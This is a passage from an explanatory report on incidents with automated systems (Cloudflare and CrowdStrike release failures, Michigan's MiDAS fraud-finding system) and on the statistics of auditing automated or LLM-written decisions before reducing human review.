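5. **Return to the last good version.** This has to work even when the new file has disabled the program that normally receives updates. CrowdStrike's withdrawal could not repair computers that had already crashed. During Cloudflare's outages, security systems kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed.

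### Staged release at Cloudflare by late 2026

Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (December 2025) that it had released software in stages but sent out configuration changes almost instantly. It planned to use the same staged process for both by the end of March 2026. Under this process, each team defines in advance how to recognise a failed release, and software automatically reverses it.

The project to make changes safer then caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task that was supposed to remove customer-owned blocks of internet addresses when customers asked. A mistake in its query made it request all of these blocks instead of only those awaiting removal. It withdrew about 1,100, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it.

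The task did not change every block at once, which limited the damage. But a person had to notice the problem, because Cloudflare had not yet built an automatic halt for unusually large withdrawals. The outage lasted just over six hours, mostly because of repairs. Stopping the task was not enough for about 300 blocks, because it had also deleted settings that engineers needed to restore.

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the project. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them if necessary. It can handle data files like the one that caused the November outage. Cloudflare expects that if the same faulty file appeared again, its software would keep using the previous file and the release would stop after reaching a small percentage of traffic.

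Staged release was Cloudflare's normal practice by late 2026, but not universal. The announcement covers the company's internal changes, which it says no longer spread instantly "in most cases", but it doesn't list the exceptions. It also doesn't explain how staged release works for a file that used to change every five minutes, or about 2,000 times a week. Cloudflare would have to produce the file less often, shorten the stages or run several releases at once.

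Cloudflare also uses AI to check all its code against a set of engineering rules. One rule bans most code from using the command that crashed the software in November. Possible violations go to a person for further review. The announcement gives no figures for how many violations the AI misses.

There is little public evidence yet of how well the new system works. In August 2026, Cloudflare's list of outage reports included no reports since the project ended, but it left out the February outage.

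### Do security rules have to spread within minutes?

The main argument against staged release is that some customers could receive a rule too late to stop an attack. Meyers told Congress that attackers are taking less and less time to move from their first break-in to their final goal. In its November report, Cloudflare called it critical to update the bot file rapidly because attackers change their methods quickly.

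A month later, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Both outages support this view. CrowdStrike's July rules were meant to collect information about possible new attack methods, and it reported no emergency that required their immediate release. In December, Cloudflare was already releasing the urgent React protection gradually, and the change that caused the outage turned off a tool that nobody needed at the time.

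A rough calculation suggests when the delay from staged release would do more harm than good. If CrowdStrike had released 40,000 updates and one of them crashed 8.5 million computers, the average is about 210 crashes per update. Staged release would avoid nearly all of these. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, staged release would be worthwhile unless the delay let attackers into more than about 210 additional computers per update. If a break-in is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 21. This estimate relies on a single outage, but it shows why a company might reasonably release a rule against a spreading attack faster than one that only collects data.

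CrowdStrike responded by keeping its rapid channel but releasing the rules in stages and letting customers choose how long to wait. According to its *default_content_update_policy*, customers can receive each category of content early, at general release or up to 72 hours later, or stay on a particular version. They can also pause updates, except those CrowdStrike classifies as critical to the system. A customer who waits a day benefits when others find problems first, but this only works if enough customers of different kinds accept updates early.

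Staged release need not take days. Cloudflare's automated systems detected both the November and December outages within about three minutes, and CrowdStrike's sensor crashed at the first named-pipe notification after it loaded the update. A first stage of ten minutes would probably have exposed all three faults if the first group had included affected systems. Faults that develop slowly or appear only in rare conditions would need a longer wait.

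## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: automated findings and weak human review

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a faulty set of rules for 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015, to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The faults at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came to light within minutes because computers stopped working. Michigan's faulty rules didn't crash anything, and many of the people who could have reported the errors didn't know that the agency had accused them.

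The system was called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The agency specified its rules by hand as "logic trees", branching questions with a fixed result at the end of each branch. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit over the system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in a 2020 ruling that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

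### From a wage discrepancy to a fraud finding

Judge Alice Batchelder details the rules in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit appeal in the same lawsuit. An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a claimant's benefits and wages.

MiDAS had only a total wage for each quarter, so it divided the total by 13 weeks and assumed the person had earned the same amount every week. Someone who claimed benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March appeared to have earned $100 a week since New Year. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice stating she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

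MiDAS then sent a questionnaire with two questions. The first asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but answering "No" made no difference. The second asked why the person believed they were entitled to benefits, and the reply determined the result:

| Reply | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or certified the claim | Fraud |
| A mistake about pay or reporting, such as giving net pay instead of gross | Overpayment, but no fraud |
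| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

None of the options let people answer that they had met the conditions for benefits. The form did not contain the word "fraud" or warn that not replying would lead to a fraud finding. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, according to the district court. A US Department of Labor investigation found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from people not replying.

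Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Failing to reply to a form is poor evidence of intent because people who never see the form don't reply either. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who are sent the form, suppose 10% have committed fraud. If 80% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent fail to reply, the rule would accuse 80 guilty people and 540 innocent ones, so only 13% of the accused would be guilty.

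For larger overpayments, the agency demanded repayment, a penalty of four times the amount overpaid, and interest of 1% a month. It billed Patti Jo Cahoo for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Batchelder cites a Michigan official who said the penalty in most other states would have been 10% to 15% of the benefits. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

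### Notice and appeal

MiDAS searched six years of old records, so many of the people it flagged had stopped claiming benefits long before. It sent letters to the last address on file, or posted a notice in the person's online account and sent an email that did not mention fraud. Thousands of letters came back undeliverable, and Batchelder writes that the agency did not follow up on them.

People had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding. The notice did not tell them that they could appeal late for a good reason. It listed a phone number for questions, but the state auditor found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered. The auditor also found that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, as FOX 17 (2016) reported.

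People at the hearings often had no access to the records behind the accusations against them. Batchelder describes the agency sending its reasons privately to the judges, and removing some judges from fraud cases after they objected. This account views the evidence in the light most favourable to the people suing, as the law requires at that stage, so a trial might have found some facts to be different.

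Even a prompt appeal didn't always prevent wrongful collection. Grant Bauserman, the plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency reviewed the information he had submitted only after that, then declared its findings void and returned the money. An appeal can prevent this harm only if the agency waits for a decision before collecting.

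### How many findings the agency reversed

News reports usually give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 fully automated findings, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, announced later and more complete figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

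| Review | Type of finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2016 | Automated | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, unfinished | Staff involved | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Staff involved | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review therefore reversed about 34,000 automated findings and 10,000 that involved staff, or 70% of the total. If it included the first 22,427 cases and left those results unchanged, about 75% of the remaining automated findings were reversed. In that case, the first batch's 93% reversal rate was higher than the rate for the rest, and it should not be applied to the whole system.

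The final figures leave out 4,955 findings that people had already challenged on appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a separate figure from the state auditor: judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the appeal results can't be used to estimate the error rate for all findings.

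A reversal also doesn't mean that the person was entitled to the money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have owed the original sum, though not the penalty. The agency was judging its own cases and had reasons to play down its mistakes. But even a mistake only about intent could account for most of what a person was told to pay, because penalties were as high as four times the overpayment.

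The division between automated and staff findings is less certain than the table suggests. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the district court noted that the records showed "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside the decisive changes. Those changes took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The count of findings with staff involvement also changed, from about 28,000 in the agency's May 2017 figures to 22,589 in the final review.

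### What the staff added

Human review may not explain the whole difference between 85% and 44%, because the two groups contained different kinds of cases. People who ticked "Other" left the automatic process, while those who never replied could stay in it until the end. Staff therefore probably saw more people who had received the form and explained themselves. To measure the effect of human review, the agency would have had to assign similar cases to the two processes at random.

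Staff also used the same logic trees as the software. Michelle Davison's case shows that their involvement could make little difference. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the steps in her file. The agency sent a questionnaire to an address where, by her account, she no longer lived, and a notice sent there two weeks later was returned as undeliverable. She phoned in December 2014 to give a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding in January 2015. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

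The reasons for the reversals suggest that inattention was not the main problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives them for 6,872 findings that had involved staff:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% |
| Reviewers contacted the person and learned something new | 15% |
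| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office had returned the case | 0.5% |

The Department of Labor had disallowed wage averaging by the time of this review, so reviewers reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. So in almost 95% of the reversals, the second reviewer had either a stricter standard of evidence or more information. An examiner who read the original file more carefully but followed the original rules would probably have made most of the same mistakes.

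CSG, a consulting company, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that examiners make them. It had also proposed a clearer questionnaire, with a title showing that it concerned fraud. The agency adopted neither suggestion. But CSG had also recommended the wage averaging, and its proposal would have required examiners to get a manager's approval to reject the software's recommendation. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. Since so many findings later proved wrong, that reluctance may have been one of the agency's better safeguards.

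### The lawsuits

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November, the Department of Labor concluded that the agency's practices had broken federal law in six ways. Three lawsuits then dealt with different parts of the damage.

In the first, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to stop collecting money until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a federal judge approved the agreement in January 2017.

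Cahoo and others sued officials and contractors in federal court. The court refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, because it would have to establish what notice each person had received. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the two remaining officials had immunity. By then the case concerned only four people. The majority found that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money, and that no earlier case had clearly made such a procedure illegal. The majority still criticized MiDAS, writing that it does not "make sense to empower a computer program to make fraud findings" that depend on intent. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

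Two of the four, Mendyk and Cole, had signed agreements with the agency admitting fraud, although Mendyk said in the lawsuit that her error was unintentional. A procedure can be faulty even when the accused person is guilty, and they complained that the agency had not given them a fair chance to answer.

Bauserman's case in the state courts led to compensation. The state first argued that people had sued too late. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit began when the agency took someone's money. In 2022, it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

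About 3,200 people shared the settlement (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency's review had covered 49,910 people. The agency separately promised $20.8 million in refunds, but both payments were slow. Someone whose tax refund the agency took in 2015 could have waited almost nine years for compensation.

### Experiments on people checking automated advice

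Researchers can't tell from Michigan's records how often a reviewer catches a wrong answer, but they can measure this in experiments. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook problems the system has not flagged.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

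| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The scans with wrong suggestions might also have been harder, though that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

Even people trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from an LLM. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other. If the whole difference came from those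 three cases, the group scored about 23 percentage points lower on them.

Experiments on code review are closer to the work of reviewing AI-written rules. In a 2013 study by Edmundson and colleagues, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. People had written the application, so the result describes the limits of code review in general, not of reviewing AI-written code in particular.

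In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed programs either with or without a list of problems from an LLM. Those with the list mostly accepted its points and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor problems than the other reviewers but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. A curator who reads a classification program alongside the LLM's explanation could be influenced in the same way.

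### Conditions that help reviewers

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator in which software monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. People who also had to steer and manage fuel often overlooked these failures, particularly if the software's reliability had stayed constant. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all of them. An examiner with a queue of cases is more like the people who had several tasks.

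In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, without spending more time on the task. But they were also less likely to agree when the AI was right, so recording an opinion first makes the second opinion more independent but not necessarily more accurate. The chemists who graded reaction labels had a similar protection because they didn't know which system had produced each label. It is unclear whether the ChEBI curator had any.

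People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors are similarly rare for someone reviewing a very accurate rule. Adding known errors to the review queue makes errors more common and shows how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors (60%), they are probably missing about 40% of real errors, provided the real ones are about as hard to spot.

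De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had information about the call that did not depend on the score. Michigan's staff had the power to decide cases, but they worked from logic trees that prescribed the decision.

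### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies may do harm because they let an agency adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will correct it. They also shift blame from those who chose the system to the employee overseeing it.

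The two MiDAS contractors asked the district court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. The court rejected the argument because the logic trees required a fraud finding no matter who applied them. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. An agency could comply by having an employee confirm each finding, which is roughly what happened to Davison.

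Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. A trial on a few hundred cases would probably have been enough to stop MiDAS. With a reversal rate of 85%, about 170 of every 200 automated findings would have been wrong.

The hotline study suggests that reviewers can work well in the right conditions. Green's position allows for this, but puts the burden of proof on the agency. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people in these systems have several roles besides correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it or slowing the process down. A law should therefore specify which role a person should perform. Someone who answered the phone and could suspend collection might have helped Bauserman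 more than a second examiner, even without judging any fraud cases.

It would also be a mistake in a case like this to remove the reviewer because review is weak. Even if staff involvement accounted for only a quarter of the 41-point gap between the two groups, extending it to all 40,195 automated findings would have prevented about 4,000 false accusations. The stronger conclusion from Green's argument is that a system this inaccurate should not have run, with or without a reviewer.

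### European law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

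European data protection authorities have said that Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision when human review is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing an automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. On that reasoning, having an employee routinely confirm MiDAS's findings would probably not have made them lawful.

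The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. Agencies therefore can't rely on the original date without checking the amended timetable.

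The AI Act might not cover a system like MiDAS. The Act's introduction excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people, and Michigan's officials wrote the logic trees. If an LLM had written the same trees, the exclusion would be harder to claim, even though the finished program would contain no AI and would produce the same accusations. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in both cases because it depends on how an organisation makes the decision, not who wrote the rule.

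## How many checked decisions justify removing the check

A trial on 200 cases would have revealed that Michigan's fraud rules were unreliable, because most of their findings were wrong. Showing that a rule is accurate enough to run without review takes far more checking, because a small sample may contain no errors even if the rule makes too many.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a curator checks n randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the rule's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the curator can rule out any error rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate left is the upper bound:

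p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Except in very small samples, this is close to 3/n.

| Checks, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the curator does find errors, the bound is the error rate at which the curator would have a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer. Three errors in 300 checks give an observed rate of 1% but a bound of about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the curator needs 299 checks with no errors, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three.

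The same method shows how much the expert reviews of reaction labels and kernel bug reports can prove. The three chemists disagreed on some reactions, so the table gives their average, rounded to whole reactions.

| Decisions checked | Errors | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All LLM reaction labels | 6 of 69 | 16% |
| Reactions covered by existing rules | 2 of 47 | 13% |
| Reactions newly labelled by the agents | 4 of 22 | 37% |
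| KNighter's kernel bug reports | 29 of 90 | 41% |

KNighter's triage agent recognised all 7 real bugs in its test, but the upper bound on the share of real bugs it misses is still 35%. The test for a "plausible" checker is also weak. A checker can pass with one false alarm among five sampled warnings, a result that puts the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 66%. If half of a checker's warnings are false, it still has a 19% chance of passing on its first sample.

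### Checks that are not independent

These bounds assume that each check adds independent evidence. The three chemists produced 207 grades, but three grades for one reaction provide little evidence about other reactions, so the table counts the 69 reactions instead. KNighter's 90 reports came from at most 21 checkers, and a checker that raises one false alarm will often raise several.

The usual correction divides the sample size by a "design effect":

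design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of checks per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 21 checkers gave about 4.3 reports each and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be about 2.6. The 90 reports would be equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 41% to about 48%.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much dependence between decisions matters when an LLM judges whether AI agents have completed their tasks. Several agents attempted each task and tended to succeed or fail together. In one collection, 520 attempts at 13 tasks provided as much information as about 30 independent attempts. In another, the standard method approved a threshold that would automate 98% of the judgments. When the researchers resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in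 17.5% of the resamples, although the method was supposed to keep that figure to at most 5%.

They solve this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate the bound. A curator checking reaction labels could likewise resample whole templates, because the pipeline gives every reaction with the same template the same label. Checking ten reactions from one template therefore provides little more evidence than checking one.

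### A rare class can hide bad results

Suppose a program classifies a million items, of which 1,000 belong to the class. It finds 95% of the members and wrongly accepts 0.5% of the non-members:

| | In the class | Not in the class | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program returns yes | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Program returns no | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |

Precision is only 950 out of 5,945, or 16%, yet a random audit of 300 answers has a 22% chance of finding no errors. If it finds none, the curator would correctly conclude that the overall error rate is below 1% (it is about 0.5%), but someone who uses the "yes" answers needs to know the precision.

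Auditing only the "no" answers doesn't help much either. A sample of 300 has a 98.5% chance of containing none of the 50 missed members. Finding none would put an upper bound of 1% on the share of "no" answers that are wrong, which would allow about 9,900 missed members, nearly ten times as many as the class contains.

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to search millions of documents for the few that matter to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile to within 2 percentage points. In the example above, 2% of the "no" answers is almost 20,000 items. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that this kind of margin also applies to recall.

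### Sampling where the errors are

The simplest remedy is to sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately. A sample of 300 "yes" answers would contain about 48 correct ones, so the curator would learn that precision is roughly 12% to 20%.

To find missed members, the curator can concentrate on the "no" answers for which a second classifier returns yes. Suppose there are 5,000 of these, including 40 of the 50 missed members. If the curator checks 500 of them and 500 of the other 989,055 "no" answers, the first sample will contain about 4 missed members and the second will probably contain none.

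The curator then has to correct for the uneven sampling. The curator checked one in ten disagreements, so each error found there represents 10 items, and the 4 errors give an estimate of 40 missed members. Without this correction, the curator would apply the rate of 4 errors in 1,000 checks to all the "no" answers and report almost 4,000.

Even the corrected estimate will usually leave out the 10 members that both classifiers missed. If 500 checks of undisputed answers find no errors, the upper bound on their error rate is still 0.6%, or about 5,900 items. Oversampling disagreements therefore can't establish high recall on its own.

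In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a more general version of this approach. They divided the items into groups, sampled likely errors more heavily within each group, and reweighted the results to correct for this. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones would have.

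The gain over random sampling depends on how well the classifier's scores predict its errors. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while combining scores with groups did better. On a dataset of loan defaults, the combined method was only about 1.4 times as efficient as random sampling.

### Hundreds of programs at once

Checking 300 decisions for each of 338 programs, roughly the number in the ChEBI collection, means 101,400 checks. At one minute each, they would take one person 1,690 hours, or most of a working year.

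Some bad programs would still pass. If every program had a true error rate of 1%, about 17 of the 338 would have a clean sample by luck. To be 95% confident that no program with an error rate of 1% or more passes, the curator can divide the allowed 5% chance of a mistake by the number of programs, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each program then needs 878 clean checks, or almost 297,000 across all 338.

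A sample of 300 decisions from the whole collection would take much less work, but it only puts an upper bound on the average error rate. If each program made the same number of decisions, three programs could be wrong every time and add only 0.9 percentage points to the average. The pooled sample is useful for judging the process that writes the programs, but a curator still needs to check some decisions from each one. For small classes, checking every "yes" answer may be easiest, and half of the ChEBI classes had 90 members or fewer.

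Choosing among several programs for the same class causes a similar problem, because the one with the best audit result may have done well by chance. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives two valid ways to choose an acceptance threshold, which would also work for choosing a program. One uses the same data for choosing and testing but applies the Bonferroni correction. The other chooses on one dataset and tests only the chosen one on another, so it needs no correction.

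### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a curator plans to check 300 decisions but finds an error, so they extend the sample to 473. If they find a second error, they extend it to 628, and after a third, to 773. Each of these totals would have been valid if the curator had chosen it in advance. But extending the sample after each error gives a rule with a true error rate of 1% four chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 11%.

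Restarting the count after each error is worse, because a curator who continues until they have 300 correct decisions in a row will eventually get them. For a rule that is wrong 1% of the time, this takes about 1,900 checks on average.

The easiest solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and report all of them. A curator who wants the option to add more checks later can divide the 5% between the planned stopping points. With four equal shares, the first stopping point would require 437 clean checks instead of 299. Stopping early to reject a rule is fine, because this can't cause a bad rule to pass.

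### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer's mistakes can make a rule look better or worse than it is. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct decisions, a perfect rule will appear to have about 6 errors in 300 checks, so the upper bound on its error rate will be almost 4%. A second expert should examine the apparent errors before anyone rejects the rule.

Missed errors are more dangerous because they make a rule look more accurate than it is. If a test with planted errors shows that a reviewer catches only 60%, 300 checks that find no errors limit the true error rate to about 1.7%, not 1%. The reviewer would need about 500 such checks to reach 1%. More checks can't fix an error that the reviewer never recognises, such as one caused by a wrong definition that the reviewer and the program share.

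### The limits of testing

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the limits of testing for software that must almost never fail. Some aircraft systems, for example, had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The paper shows that if a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing it fail.

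Fixing the faults that testing reveals gives diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults usually appear first. In one military system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. The second estimate was less than four times the first, but reaching it took nearly twelve times as much testing.

A good development process adds less confidence than one might expect. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 18 good programs, that is 95%. An LLM can write hundreds of programs, so n could be much larger than in traditional engineering. But this helps only if a curator has established that the earlier programs were good, and if the next class is similar to the ones those programs covered.

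In their follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object that some readers had taken their argument to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. What it can prove depends on the system and the available evidence. They write that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so a bigger concern was whether the test could be trusted to recognise a wrong result.

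Running a classification program on test cases takes little compute, so the supply of labels limits how much testing can be done. To show that a rule is wrong less than once in a million decisions, a curator would need to check about 3 million decisions and find no errors. At one minute each, that is about 25 years of full-time work. No realistic audit can support such a claim, so a system that requires this accuracy needs other safeguards.

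### Does the record survive a change?

An audit's results apply only to items like those in the sample. CrowdStrike's years of successful updates had not tested a field that no earlier rule had used. Gradual changes in the data can also make new items unlike the sample, so a rule that runs unattended needs regular checks.

Suppose a curator checks 50 random decisions a month. If a change in the data raises the error rate to 5%, the curator has a 92% chance of finding an error in the first month. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 39%, and it takes five months of checks to reach 92%. How often to check therefore depends on how much harm the rule could do before anyone notices.

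Changing the rule could also make it less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix.

After revising a classification program, a curator can run the old and new versions on all the stored items and compare the answers. If the revision changes 2,000 answers out of a million, the earlier audit still applies to the other 998,000, so the curator only has to check the 2,000 that changed, or a sample of them. This comparison doesn't protect against the revision failing on a new kind of item.

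The curator also can't count errors found in the audit as correct decisions once someone has fixed them. If an audit finds 3 errors in 300 items and an LLM revises the program, the new version may get all 300 right, but the LLM could have just added an exception for each of the three. The 300 items have become training data, so the curator needs a new sample to show that the error rate has fallen.

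### Automating only the safe part

An organisation can automate only some of its decisions by using selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and passes the rest to a person. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and unanswered cases in 1970. Recent methods add a guarantee about the error rate among the answers the system releases.

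Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply this to a system in which one LLM answers a question, another scores the answer, and the first can revise it for up to ten rounds. Their method chooses the score an answer needs and the number of rounds allowed:

1. The team sets a maximum error rate for released answers, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance of approving settings that exceed it, such as 10%.
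2. Experts check a number of answers that the team fixed in advance.
3. For each combination of settings, the software tests whether the results rule out an error rate of 5% or more, with a correction for testing many combinations.
4. It picks the approved combination that automates the most work. If none passes, people continue to handle every case.

Cho and Sun tested this on questions about financial reports. In place of expert checks, they used the benchmark's answers, which they corrected with help from an AI coding tool. With 1,000 checks, the method approved any automation in only 3 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000, it did so in at least 29 and automated an average of 24% of the questions. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

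Trusting the scoring model without these checks was riskier. One policy released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95. It automated 77% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong.

On a set of harder questions, even 800 checks weren't enough to approve any settings at the 5% limit. The strictest settings had an observed error rate of only 1.5%, but they released few answers, so fewer than a fifth of the checks applied to them. The correction for multiple tests also raised the number of checks with no errors needed to approve those settings from 45 to as many as 88.

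The number of checks needed grows with 1/margin², where the margin is the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation, Cho and Sun needed 600 checks with a margin of 5 percentage points and 16,300 with a margin of 1 point. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth in general, even by choosing which answers to check. Experts can therefore save time by improving a mediocre rule instead of collecting more evidence about it.

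Some guarantees limit errors across the whole dataset instead of only among released answers. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) sends the items a model is least certain about to experts and uses the model's labels for the rest. With overall errors limited to 5%, this method needed 14% to 60% fewer expert labels on the paper's text and image datasets. The models were older, so the reduction could be larger today.

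For a rare class, an overall error limit can be meaningless. The program with 16% precision is wrong on only 0.5% of all items, so it would meet a 1% limit without any expert labels. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the total risk from all released cases and the risk per released case. A team should choose the guarantee that matches the harm, which for a rare class usually means a separate limit for "yes" answers.

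All these guarantees also assume that the expert is correct. *READY or Not* (2026) instead evaluates the combined system, including the outcome of human review. This matters when the cases the software refers to people are also difficult for them.

### Comparing the cost of review with the harm

Let c be the cost of reviewing one decision, h the harm from one error and p the rate of errors that a reviewer would catch. Review prevents an average harm of p × h per decision, so removing it is worthwhile if:

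p × h < c

The curator doesn't know p but can use the upper bound from an audit. After n clean checks the bound is about 3/n, so the number needed is:

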